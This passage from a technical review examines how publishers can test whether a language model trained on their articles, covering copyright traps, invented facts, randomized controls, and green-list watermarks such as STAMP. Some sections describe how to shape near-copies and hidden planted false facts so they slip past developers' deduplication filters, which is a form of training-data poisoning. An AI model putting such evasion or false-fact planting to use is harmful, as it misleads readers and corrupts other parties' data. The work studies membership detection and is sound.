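| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

With 10 tokens replaced, one exact copy and nine near-copies had the same effect as about seven exact copies. The value of a near-copy was similar in the other models, with a low of 0.60 in Google's Gemma-2B. Shilov and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. This affected the AUCs a great deal but the value of a near-copy only a little.

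Inserting words may work better than replacing them. When Shilov and colleagues kept all 100 tokens but inserted a random token after every 20, each near-copy had 0.83 times the effect of an exact copy. These near-copies share no passage longer than about 20 tokens, which is well below the filter's limit. But the researchers did not test these traps against a filter, and a random word in the middle of a sentence may look odd.

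Full rewording works much less well. Shilov and colleagues asked three language models to paraphrase the traps, and each paraphrase had between 0.13 and 0.34 of the effect of an exact copy. Paraphrases that kept more of the original four-word sequences had more effect. Copies with 15% of their tokens replaced at random had 0.43 of the effect, even though this badly damages the meaning. Memorisation in the models tested therefore depended mainly on shared words, not shared meaning. An author who varies a trap will do better to keep most of its wording, and whether the changes make sense matters much less.

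The high AUCs in these experiments may not carry over to a commercial model. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.964 in GPT-Neo, but only 0.552 in CroissantLLM's original training. Shilov and colleagues trained an existing model on only 8.8 million tokens, and chose learning rates that produced clear memorisation. The value of a near-copy relative to an exact copy is more likely to carry over. If it does, 300 articles, each containing a near-copy with 10% of its tokens changed, would be worth roughly 195 exact copies. This is an extrapolation, because no one in these studies trained a large model from scratch on near-copies.

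Near-copies should not look unusual in a large dataset. Shilov and colleagues examined sequences that occurred exactly 1,000 times in SlimPajama and found that each also had about 4,000 near-copies on average, differing from it by no more than 14 small edits. Many come from templated text, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ little except in the name and a few facts. A developer who removed all such text would lose a lot of ordinary data.

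### Invented facts

Cui and colleagues take variation further. Their marker is a made-up fact that many documents express in different words, so the model has to learn the fact itself. They create it in three steps:

1. A program picks a category, such as food or clothing, from a list based on FrameNet, a database of word meanings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, invents a name for something in that category.
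2. For each attribute of the invented thing, such as its country of origin, GPT-4o-mini lists 50 plausible answers, and the program picks one at random.
3. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B writes a series of different documents that describe the thing and its attributes.

Their main example is "Heritage Pie", a dish from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. To test a model, they calculate its loss on a plain statement of these facts and on 1,000 control statements. The controls keep the pie's name but draw other attributes from the lists, so the pie might come from France and contain turkey. They report the result as a z-score.

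This design needs several attributes because with one attribute and 50 possible answers, the p-value could never be lower than 1/50, however well the model had memorized the fact. Four attributes with 50 answers each give 6.25 million combinations. Cui and colleagues found that additional attributes also made the marker stronger.

#### How well models memorise them

Most of the experiments used models with 160 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100 million tokens from Dolma. Cui and colleagues treated a z-score below −1.7 as significant, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. With 256 or more documents about the pie, the result was significant at every document length they tried. Longer documents needed fewer copies to reach significance. Results were similar whether the text about the pie formed separate documents or sat inside existing ones, which would help a news site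 that wanted to hide the text in its articles.

Cui and colleagues compared four sets of documents: identical copies, paraphrases, separately written descriptions, and descriptions in different styles such as news reports and forum posts. The more the documents varied, the weaker the marker was, although the differences became small when there were many documents. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that a paraphrase has much less effect than an exact copy.

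The marker also became weaker as the training data grew to 1 billion tokens. Models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters memorised it better than the smallest model, but only up to 256 documents. Beyond that the order reversed, possibly because 100 million tokens are too few to train the larger models properly. Cui and colleagues expect the method to work in commercial models, partly because BLOOM memorised hashes. That evidence is indirect, because hashes repeat exactly, unlike invented facts.

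#### How well they survive filters

Cui and colleagues tested several markers against deduplication filters, using 10 million tokens from Dolma. For the invented fact, they added 25 documents of 100 tokens each. The longest phrase these documents shared was "The Heritage Pie is a", far too short to trigger the 50-token rule. No two were similar enough to be caught by a filter that compares whole documents. The documents also resembled ordinary training data in phrase frequency and predictability, although a developer looking for markers could still look for other patterns.

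This comparison favoured invented facts more than it appears to, because it used only 25 documents, far fewer than the 256 that gave reliable detection in the memorisation experiments. A larger set written by the same model would probably share more and longer phrases.

Wu and Cao (2026) reached a different result in *SLIM*. Invented facts failed both a filter for repeated 13-token sequences and a check based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Wu and Cao were comparing the method with their own marker, and they may have generated the documents differently. Their filter is also much stricter than the 50-token rule, so an invented fact could survive ordinary deduplication and still fail their test. The filter follows a procedure that GPT-3's developers used, in which they searched for 13-word overlaps to find test questions that had leaked into the training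 data.

The larger practical problem for a news site may be the false information itself. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding it from human readers and argue that it would affect only people who copy the site without permission, but search engines and licensed partners also copy web pages and might repeat it. An editor would have to choose a false claim that could do no harm if it spread.

#### Asking the model about the fact

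After pretraining, developers train their models further to follow instructions and answer questions, which could weaken a marker. To test this, Cui and colleagues took OLMo-7B, already pretrained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens that included 1,000 documents about Heritage Pie. The z-score was −5.4, and it weakened only to −4.6 after they trained the model on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions.

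Because the model could now answer questions, they could also test it without using token probabilities. They asked about each attribute of the pie 100 times, with a different random seed each time, and checked whether the answer contained the right word. On average, 76.5% of the answers did. For comparison, they drew random combinations of attributes and calculated how often the model's answers would have matched those. Relative to these random combinations, the match rate for the true attributes had a z-score of 15.78.

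That z-score should not be converted into a probability with a normal curve. Most random combinations match none of the model's answers and a few match one or two, so their scores are far from normally distributed. The 100 repetitions are also not independent evidence, because a model that has learned one wrong answer may give it every time. Ranking the published combination among the alternatives is safer. If all four lists had 50 entries, ranking all the combinations could give a p-value as low as 1 in 6.25 million.

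The conditions favoured detection. Documents about the pie made up about half a percent of the added training text, and they came near the end of the model's training. Cui and colleagues also asked their questions in a format the model had just been trained on. At the same density, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain 150 million documents about Heritage Pie. A model may need far fewer to learn the fact, but the experiment does not show how many. A site with 300 articles therefore could not count on detecting their use by asking a commercial model about its invented pie.

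## When a trap counts as random, and what goes wrong when it does not

Copyright traps have another difficulty besides weak memorisation. To interpret a low loss on a trap, its owner has to know how low the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on that trap. Two papers from 2024 argue that the published work on traps does not establish this.

Wei and colleagues argue that no hypothesis test can apply to copyright traps because the traps involve no inserted randomness. Nobody knows how a model that never trained on a trap would behave on it, whereas a randomly drawn marker can be compared with the others that could have been drawn. Zhang and colleagues, whose objection is narrower, regard copyright traps as a form of random canary but point out that Meeus and colleagues do not consider a rank test or show how to limit the false-positive rate.

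The traps that Meeus and colleagues used were random, as Zhang and colleagues say and Wei and colleagues deny. Meeus and colleagues made their controls by rerunning the same sampler with a different random seed until they had as many controls as traps of each length in each perplexity band, so the traps and controls differed only in the seed. Zhang and colleagues are also right that the study left something out. It reports AUCs over hundreds of traps, which do not give a single author a p-value.

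An author could add the missing test without changing the trap. They would generate 999 more texts of the same length in the same perplexity band, score all 1,000 on the suspect model, and rank the published one among them. This test is valid even though the language model that generates the texts does not produce every text with equal probability.

The objection is stronger against the study's other kind of trap, a passage copied from the book itself. The controls for these traps were passages from the 500 books left out of training. That comparison is fair across hundreds of randomly assigned books, but a single author's writing may be unusually easy or hard for models to predict. An author could instead choose a passage at random from their own book to repeat, and use the book's other passages as controls. If the developer trained on the book, the model will have seen those passages too,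 though far less often, so the test would lose a little power.

*SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference research, checked whether the synthetic traps and their controls differ in wording. A classifier that saw only the words of 500 traps and 500 controls, each 100 tokens long, had an AUC of 0.543 (standard deviation 0.037), which is close to chance. A check like this can reveal a difference but can't rule one out, since a better classifier might find it. A record showing that one program produced both groups is stronger evidence.

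### A draw that someone can repeat

A trap counts as random if a recorded procedure chose it using random numbers and can be run again to produce controls. The appearance of the text is irrelevant. A string that an editor types by banging on the keyboard looks random, but no program can produce more strings in the same way. "A few days ago, I started a new exercise routine" looks like ordinary prose, yet it can support a valid p-value because Meeus and colleagues recorded how they generated it.

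The same generator can produce gibberish or fluent prose at different settings. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) studied how much models reveal about private emails used in further training. They had a language model write canaries at temperatures from 0.8 to 3, then inserted 3,000 of them and held out another 3,000 from the same distribution as controls. As the temperature approaches infinity, all tokens become equally likely and the output becomes a string of random tokens. The test is equally valid at every temperature, although its power may differ.

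The record has to include everything that influenced the text: the model and its exact version, the prompt, the temperature, the length, any limit on which tokens the sampler may choose, and any rule for discarding results. Meeus and colleagues varied the temperature and discarded surplus texts once a perplexity band was full, so a faithful set of controls has to repeat both steps. An editor is safer using an open model and keeping a copy of its weights, because a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

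#### A sentence written by hand

Suppose the editor makes up a sentence about a mayor who never existed and adds it to all 300 articles. No random procedure produced the sentence, so the editor can't rerun one to generate others for comparison. The editor could write 99 more sentences after the model's release, but they might differ from the first in length, style or subject, and a model could assign a higher probability to the first for those reasons.

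The editor can avoid this by writing all 100 sentences before publication and having a program draw one at random. Each sentence then has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing on the site, so it no longer matters that a person wrote them or that some are easier to predict than others. Privacy researchers also write their test examples, called canaries, before randomly choosing which to use. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* allows auditors to construct canaries that are especially easy to detect, because independent coin tosses later determine which ones go into the training data. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses an optimisation program to design easily detected canary images, which also go through a random draw before training.

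With one sentence drawn from 100, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.01. The editor could reach a lower p-value with only 20 sentences by arranging them in ten pairs and tossing a coin to decide which sentence in each pair to publish. If the model's loss were lower on the published sentence in all ten pairs, the p-value would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. But the model would have to memorise ten sentences instead of one, so the site would need to carry enough copies of each.

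#### A machine-written sentence whose origin is lost

An editor who asked a chatbot for an unusual sentence, published it and saved nothing else is not much better off than one who wrote the sentence by hand. The chatbot's developer may have since replaced the model, or the editor may have forgotten the prompt. Sentences from a newer model or a reconstructed prompt could differ from the published one in ways that affect the suspect model's loss.

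*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) compares this situation to an observational study, as opposed to a randomised clinical trial. It corrects for differences unrelated to training, such as the age of the texts, by estimating each text's propensity score, the probability that a text with its features belongs to the member group. This requires a sample of known members and non-members whose features overlap. The editor has only one trap, and whether the model trained on it is in dispute, so the editor cannot use this correction.

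The trap can sometimes still be used in a valid test if the editor saved more than the published sentence. Suppose they gave the chatbot the same prompt in 50 separate conversations, kept all the replies and published the first one without reading the others. The other 49 are valid controls even if the chatbot no longer exists, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/50. Without such a batch, the editor's best option is to add a properly randomized marker to later articles.

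#### A random detail in a machine-written fact

The invented facts that Cui and colleagues tested combine random and non-random elements. GPT-4o-mini generated the name "Heritage Pie", and the researchers chose to give it a country, a protein, a vegetable and a fruit. Neither choice has to be random, because every control shares the same name and categories. The test depends only on the random draw of Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya from the lists of candidates. An editor using this method would need to keep the lists, but not the prompts that produced them.

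A program has to make that draw. If the editor asks a chatbot to pick a country at random, it may choose some countries much more often than others. The controls would then have to come from asking the same chatbot the same question, not from drawing countries from the list with equal probability.

### Picking the best of ten candidates

A trap does not count as random if the editor chooses it from among a generator's outputs, even if the generator is well recorded. Suppose the editor generates ten candidate traps, measures each one's loss under an open model and publishes the most predictable because it reads most naturally. Later they compare it with 999 unselected controls.

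Assume that the suspect model never trained on the site and that it ranks texts by loss in the same order as the open model. At a threshold of 5%, the published trap leads to an accusation whenever at least one of the ten candidates was among the most predictable 5% of texts. The probability of this is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A test that should produce false accusations 5% of the time would produce them 40% of the time. The table gives the actual rate for other thresholds and numbers of candidates.

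| Candidates generated | True rate at a nominal 5% | True rate at a nominal 1% | True rate at a nominal 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 9.5% |

Two models will rarely rank texts in exactly the same order, so these are worst cases for this kind of selection. If the losses under the two models follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, choosing the most predictable of ten texts raises the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to about 29%. With a correlation of 0.5, the rate is about 17%. The editor would not know the correlation for a commercial model before testing it.

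Selecting the least predictable candidate has the opposite effect. A false accusation would then require all ten candidates to be among the most predictable 5%, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so the test becomes far too cautious. The least predictable of ten texts typically has a loss about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so training has to lower it by about 3.1 standard deviations to reach the 5% threshold, compared with 1.6 for an average trap. Meeus and colleagues found that strange traps were easier to detect when compared with equally strange controls. This finding may well tempt editors to select the least predictable candidate, but the advantage could easily disappear against ordinary controls.

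#### Selecting the controls in the same way

The editor can restore the bound by selecting every control the same way as the trap. For each control, the program generates ten candidates, measures them with the same open model and keeps the least predictable, or the most predictable if that was the original rule. Making 999 controls therefore requires 9,990 candidates. The published trap and its controls then come from the same procedure, so they are exchangeable again and the test regains its power.

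A program cannot repeat a choice made by eye, but an editor who wants to check traps for offensive or embarrassing content can approve a few hundred candidates before the program draws from them. If the editor has already chosen a trap, a cruder remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, 0.007 becomes 0.07. The corrected p-value is valid whatever the reason for the choice, but only if the editor remembers how many candidates there were and can still produce unselected controls.

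One-sided selection has already biased a well-known dataset. The creators of the Pile divided it at random into training and held-out text, and *SoK* found that a classifier using words alone could barely tell the two apart, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven subsets. However, the held-out texts shared many phrases with the training texts, so other researchers built the MIMIR dataset by removing the held-out texts with the most overlap. They did not filter the training texts in the same way. In the stricter version of MIMIR, the classifier's AUC rose to 0.73 for scientific papers from arXiv and 0.86 for code from GitHub. A membership test could therefore score well on this data without detecting any memorisation.

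### How varied the generator has to be

A perfectly recorded sampler is still useless if it keeps producing the same text. Let q be the probability that the sampler produces the published trap. Each control has probability q of being identical to that trap. An identical control has the same loss, and ties count against the editor, so with many controls at least a share q of them will do as well as the published trap. The p-value therefore will not settle below q, however many controls the editor scores. This limit is called an entropy floor, because entropy measures how varied a random source is.

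For a trap of n tokens, q can be calculated from the perplexity of the trap under the sampler:

q = 1 / perplexityⁿ

A five-token trap with a perplexity of 3 has a q of 1/243, or about 0.004, so the p-value could not get as low as 0.001. With 100 tokens and a perplexity of 5, q is about 10⁻⁷⁰, and the floor on the p-value is too low to matter in practice. But the perplexity has to reflect the sampler's actual settings. At a temperature close to zero, a model almost always outputs the most probable token, so it may generate the same 100 tokens every time. Every control would then tie with the trap, and the p-value would be 1 even if the suspect model had memorized the text.

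The exposure score that Carlini and colleagues introduced has a corresponding ceiling. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) describes a version that ranks a canary against n sampled alternatives, with a maximum score of log₂(n). To get a very low p-value, the editor needs both a varied generator and many controls.

The floor is easy to miss when the controls are made by altering the published text. Suppose an invented fact has one random detail, a country drawn from a list of 50, and the editor scores 1,000 controls that each name one of the other 49. If the suspect model happens to assign the published country the highest probability, the published fact will score better than every control, and the p-value will appear to be 1/1,001. But the program had a 1 in 50 chance of drawing that country, so the true false-positive rate is 2%, about 20 times as high.

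If the controls can also name the published country, about 20 of the 1,000 will tie with the published fact, and the p-value will be about 0.02, as it should be. Cui and colleagues write that they replaced the published details with alternatives from the lists, which suggests that their controls excluded them. They used four details, which makes the problem smaller unless one detail dominates the loss. An editor can avoid the problem by drawing the controls from the complete lists.

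### When other models have trained on the generator's output

Much of the text on the web now comes from language models, so a developer may have trained the suspect model on a large amount of text from the model that generated the trap. The suspect model might then predict any text in that style well, including a trap that was not in its training data.

A suspect model trained on machine-written text may predict a machine-written trap more easily. This doesn't affect the p-value if the controls come from the same generator, because the model will predict them more easily too. The developer's collection of machine-written text has no connection with the editor's seed, so the trap and the controls remain exchangeable. The same is true if the suspect model is a later version of the generator. The p-value could be misleading if the editor compared a machine-written trap with sentences written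 by people, because a model trained on machine-written text could assign the trap a higher probability for its style alone.

The comparison is also unfair if the trap can reach the suspect model by a route that is closed to the controls. For example, if the editor generates the trap with a commercial chatbot, and the company saves the conversation and trains its next model on it, that model could learn the trap without any contact with the news site. Controls generated later would be new to it. The editor can prevent this by running an open model on their own computer, or by generating all 1,000 texts with the chatbot before drawing the one to publish, so that the company has had the same access to each.

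Testing can cause the same imbalance. To score the trap and its 999 controls, the editor may have to send them all to the developer, who might train the next model on them. If the editor tests that model with new controls, the comparison will be unfair, because the model may have seen the published trap in the earlier queries but not the new controls. Reusing the original 999 controls keeps the comparison fair, although the test may lose some power because the model could have learned them too.

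A trap's influence can also pass from one model to another. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model on emails containing canaries, had it write new emails, and trained a second model only on those. The second model could still distinguish the original canaries from the controls, and they report that this was a more sensitive test than looking for copied phrases in the generated emails. Their canaries were in a small, specialised dataset, so the effect would presumably be much weaker for a trap on a single website. But if one company trained on the news site and another trained on the output of the first company's model, the second company's model could in principle show a trace of the trap. A low p-value would then correctly indicate that the trap had influenced the second model, but it would be wrong to conclude that the second company had copied the site.

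### Correcting for how predictable a text is

The ratio score that Meeus and colleagues used relies on a reference model, LLaMA-2, to correct for how predictable each trap is. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar correction by subtracting the log-probability that the model assigned to each canary before the extra training.

Suppose, for example, that a suspect model's losses on unseen traps have a standard deviation of 1, mostly because some traps are harder to predict than others. Subtracting the reference model's loss reduces the standard deviation to 0.2. Training on a trap lowers its loss by 0.4, which is 0.4 standard deviations without the subtraction and 2 with it. If the losses follow a normal distribution, the subtraction raises the power of a test at the 5% level from about 11% to about 64%.

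Correcting with a reference model cannot replace a random draw. Suppose the editor's hand-written trap has a loss of 3.0 under the suspect model and 3.5 under the reference model, a ratio of 0.86. The suspect model may have trained on the trap, but it may also be a better model in general, or have trained on more local news. To find out whether 0.86 is unusually low, the editor would need the ratios for other texts that could equally well have been published, and a hand-written trap has no such alternatives. Wei and colleagues make the same point about earlier work that compared a suspect model with a standard one. That comparison avoids training further models but provides no statistical guarantee.

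When the trap was drawn at random, even a poor reference model won't cause false accusations, because the editor applies the same formula to the trap and the controls. It only reduces the test's power. *SoK* notes that the benefit of a reference model depends on what it was trained on and how well it handles unfamiliar text. LLaMA-2 wrote the traps in CroissantLLM, which probably also affected which reference models worked well on them. The reference model's training should have ended before the trap appeared online. If it also trained on the trap, its own loss on the trap would be lower, and the ratio would understate the suspect model's memorisation.

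*SoK* tried 14 scores on the traps with 1,000 copies. The ratio to LLaMA-2 had the highest AUC, at 0.704, compared with 0.592 for the loss alone. Researchers can reasonably compare methods this way, but an editor with a single trap has to choose the reference model and the score in advance.

### SIGIL and its matched controls

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes a marking method intended for use in court and claims a controlled false-positive rate, but the method has no random draw to support that claim. The owner adds five kinds of canaries: rare words such as "vellichor", odd technical phrases, inverted word order, distinctive claims about a topic, and unusual identifiers in computer code. To test a model, the owner measures its log-probabilities for 30 queries about the canaries and 30 "matched" control queries. A Welch t-test then compares the averages of the two groups and gives a p-value.

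The t-test is valid only if a model that never trained on the canaries would give both sets of queries the same log-probability on average. Weinberg doesn't explain how to find controls that meet this condition. Even without training on the canaries, a model may assign a higher probability to "vellichor" than to the word chosen to match it, or to one technical phrase than to another. In the t-test, such a difference would look like evidence of training.

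Under SIGIL's own assumptions, a small mismatch between the two groups of queries would cause many false positives. Weinberg assumes that the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.155. With 30 queries in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.155 × √(2/30), or 0.04. If a model that was not trained on the marked documents happens to give the canary queries log-probabilities that are 0.04 higher on average, the false-positive rate at a nominal 5% is about 26%. Weinberg assumes that marking 10% of the documents would raise the average by 0.044, slightly more than this mismatch. Using more queries would raise the false-positive rate further, because the standard error would shrink while the mismatch stayed the same. With 300 in each group, the standard error is about 0.013 and the false-positive rate is about 94%.

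SIGIL's experiments could not have revealed this problem, because none of the 36,000 trials involved a language model. A program drew numbers from normal distributions, with a higher average for "trained" models than for "untrained" ones. Untrained models' scores centred on zero because the program gave their canary and control queries the same average. Weinberg acknowledges that the trials were simulated and names tests on real models as the main task for future work, but still presents the method as suitable for forensic proceedings. He also claims that its signal survives complete rewording because models retain associations between topics. However, the simulation contained no text, and Weinberg chose how much signal rewording would remove.

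One of the main results also looks wrong by the paper's own figures. Weinberg states that SIGIL detects 73.4% of large models trained on heavily marked data at a false-positive rate of 1%, and concludes that a positive result favours training by about 73 to 1. But the average score of those models is 2.35 and the threshold is 2.326, so only about half of them should exceed it. The ratio would then be about 51 to 1, and lower still if imperfect matching pushed the false-positive rate above 1%.

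SIGIL's canaries would support a valid test with one small change. Before publication, the owner could prepare two rare words or two invented phrases for each of the 30 places, publish one chosen by coin toss, and keep the other as a control. Under the null hypothesis, the published version would have an even chance of receiving the higher probability from the model, however badly the two were matched. If it received the higher probability in 22 of the 30 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.008.

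## Markers made by rewording the text

Random strings, traps and invented facts are additions to the articles that a developer could find and delete. An owner can instead have a program reword the articles using a secret key, which spreads the marker through their ordinary wording. A developer could remove such a marker only by rewording the articles again or leaving them out. The drawback is that the owner has to publish the program's altered text.

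### Green lists

Several of these methods borrow a technique that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023 for recognising machine-written text. Before a language model generates each token, a program uses a secret key and the last few tokens as a random seed to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, often of equal size. It then adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies the probability of each green token relative to each red one by e^δ.

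Suppose two words are equally likely to come next and only one is green. With δ = 2, the probability of choosing the green word rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word had started at 99%, the model would still choose it 93% of the time. The key therefore mainly affects places where several words would fit.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a science test. The reworded question "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?" has 73% green tokens, compared with 47% for a version reworded without the key.

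A share of 73% is about 11 green tokens out of 15. If a text has no connection with the key and the lists are of equal size, each token is like a coin toss, with an even chance of being green, and the chance of 11 or more green tokens is 0.059. One question is weak evidence, but 20 questions like it would have 220 green tokens out of 300, and the chance of at least that many is about 10⁻¹⁶.

### The trace in a trained model

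The editor knows that the articles are watermarked and wants to find out whether a model trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the bias. The model learns which words tend to follow each phrase in the reworded articles, and those words are green more often than they would be by chance. Its own predictions then favour green words after the same phrases, but not after other phrases, because each phrase has its own unrelated green list.

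To look for this trace, the tester runs the articles through the suspect model in what Sander and colleagues call reading mode:

1. At each position in an article, the tester notes which token the model considers most likely to come next, whatever the article actually says there.
2. The tester rebuilds the green list for that position from the key and the preceding tokens.
3. The prediction scores 1 if it is green and 0 if it is red.

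Let N be the number of predictions and γ the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Under the null hypothesis, the model never trained on the articles. Because the key is random, the model's predictions then have no connection to the green lists, and each has probability γ of being green. The total score therefore follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability γ.

A model that has not trained on the articles does not fail this test merely because it predicts words well. Its correct guesses are usually green, because the next word usually is. But when the word it expects is red, the rewording program tends to avoid that word, and the model's wrong guess counts as red. Averaged over random keys, these red guesses cancel out the extra green ones.

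#### Why the tester must drop repeated contexts

The binomial distribution requires independent predictions, and repetition breaks this in two ways.

The first is that the same preceding tokens always produce the same green list. Suppose the tester uses lists based on the last two tokens and scores 10,000 predictions, 400 of which are "police" after "according to". All 400 are scored against the same list. If "police" is on it, the expected number of green predictions is 5,200 instead of 5,000, which is four standard deviations too high, and the binomial formula gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. This would happen to half of all innocent developers. The tester therefore scores each combination of preceding tokens and predicted token only once.

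A model may also copy from the text in front of it. Sander and colleagues give the example of an article that contains the sentence "The weather is nice" twice. When "The weather is" appears the second time, any competent model is likely to predict "nice". If the rewording program chose "nice" because it was green, the model will appear to have learned the key when it has only copied the earlier sentence. The test can avoid this by skipping any context that has already occurred in the text the model is reading.

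Sander and colleagues measured the effect on a model that had not trained on watermarked text, so the p-values should have averaged 0.5. Without the second rule, they averaged 0.053 in reading mode. In generation mode, where the tester prompts the model with watermarked questions and scores the answers it writes, they averaged less than 10⁻³⁰. With both rules, the averages were 0.46 and 0.42. Both are still slightly below 0.5, perhaps because shorter phrases within the contexts repeat.

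The 2025 paper suggests that people could choose between rewordings made with different keys, but this choice can also spoil the test, because it repeats the best-of-ten problem. An editor who keeps the version that reads best will tend to keep keys that put natural words on the green list, and a model predicts natural words even if it wasn't trained on the articles.

### Green lists in pretraining

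The 2024 experiments tested fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Llama-1 7B was trained on 100,000 instructions and answers in three passes. When 5% of them were watermarked, reading mode gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even though the tester used watermarked texts that were not in the training data. A second round of fine-tuning, on text written by people, raised a typical p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which made the trace weaker but still detectable.

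The 2025 experiments are closer to the news site's situation. Sander and colleagues used a strong watermark (δ = 4) to reword three benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which are collections of school science questions, and a sample of 5,000 MMLU questions. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, adding the benchmarks a set number of times. The table gives the p-values.

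| Times each benchmark occurred | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | MMLU sample (325,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

The trace was small even in the strongest cases. After 16 repetitions of ARC-Easy, 53% of the model's predictions were green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the tester scored 47,000 predictions, so the green share would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.23 percentage points. The three-point excess was therefore 13 standard deviations, which gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

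The number of preceding tokens that determine each list also matters, because the test needs so many predictions. With one token instead of two, more contexts repeated, so the tester could score only 28,000 predictions, and the p-value rose to about 10⁻²⁶. Shorter contexts had worked better in the 2024 fine-tuning experiments, because each one appears more often in the training text and the model learns its bias more thoroughly. For a small collection, the loss of predictions outweighs this advantage.

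For the reason given in the first section, the p-value is not an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark, although Sander and colleagues describe it as one.

If the news site's 300 articles average 600 tokens, they total 180,000 tokens, more than ARC-Easy and fewer than the MMLU sample. But each article may occur only once in the training data, and nobody has shown that the trace would survive in a set of 15 trillion tokens, which is 1,500 times as large as the one in this experiment.

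### STAMP

In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi also reword text with green lists, but they compare versions of each document instead of counting green tokens. An open model, Llama-3 70B, generates several versions of each document, each with a different key. The owner publishes one version and keeps the other m private. If a suspect model was trained on the published versions, they should be more predictable to it than the private ones.

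For each document i, the tester with grey-box access calculates

dᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the m private versions

and then, over all n documents,

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of the differences and s is their standard deviation. This is a paired t-test, and a strongly negative t counts as evidence of training. Pairing helps because documents differ far more from one another in predictability than two versions of the same document do.

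Comparing published versions with private ones avoids a flaw in earlier work that compared human-written text with machine rewordings of it. Language models tend to prefer machine-written text in general. A simple classifier could tell originals from rewordings with an AUC above 0.8 on most of the collections Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi examined, but could barely tell published versions from private ones, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57.

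#### The Pythia experiment

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi continued pretraining Pythia-1B on 6.7 billion tokens of web text. They mixed in the published versions of 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with each question appearing once. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the training text. In a second run, on about 3.3 billion tokens, they added 500 abstracts of research papers and 44 posts from the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*. They treated each newsletter paragraph as a separate document in the test.

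| Collection | STAMP p-value | Without pairing | Without the green lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| Paper abstracts | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | not reported |
| Newsletter posts | 0.0024 | 0.07 | not reported |

The last column shows that plain rewordings also leave a trace, and that the green lists lower the p-value by a factor of roughly 20 to 200. The green lists lead to less expected words, which a model memorises better. This agrees with what Meeus and colleagues found for strange traps.

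If these p-values are sound, STAMP is much more sensitive than counting green tokens. When the two were compared with four copies of each question in 2 billion tokens and a moderate watermark, reading mode gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks, while STAMP's were too small to print. The newsletter result is relevant to the news site because 44 posts that each occurred once were enough. However, Pythia-1B had already been trained before the short final stage that included the posts. The signal weakened as Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi added more web text, although the decline was slight between 4 and 6 billion tokens.

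#### Too many false positives

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi checked for false positives by running the test for all six collections on five models that had not trained on the marked text. The lowest of the 30 p-values was 0.12. But they used the same published and private versions of each collection for all five models, so the check covered only six sets of rewordings.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang checked more thoroughly by drawing 1,000 random sets of keys for each clean model and counting how often STAMP would have flagged it. On MMLU, the false-positive rate reached 15.8%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. If the true rate were that high and the five models tended to agree, six sets of rewordings would produce no false alarms about 36% of the time, so the original check could easily have missed the problem.

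This happens because the t-test estimates the uncertainty in d̄ from the variation between documents, as if each document were a separate draw. But the owner draws the keys once and uses the same published key to reword every document. Test questions share many phrases, such as "which of the following". A key that happens to put an awkward word on the green list after one of them will make the published version less predictable throughout the collection, and another key will make it more predictable. For any given set of keys, the average difference for a model that was not trained on the published version is therefore usually a little above or below zero.

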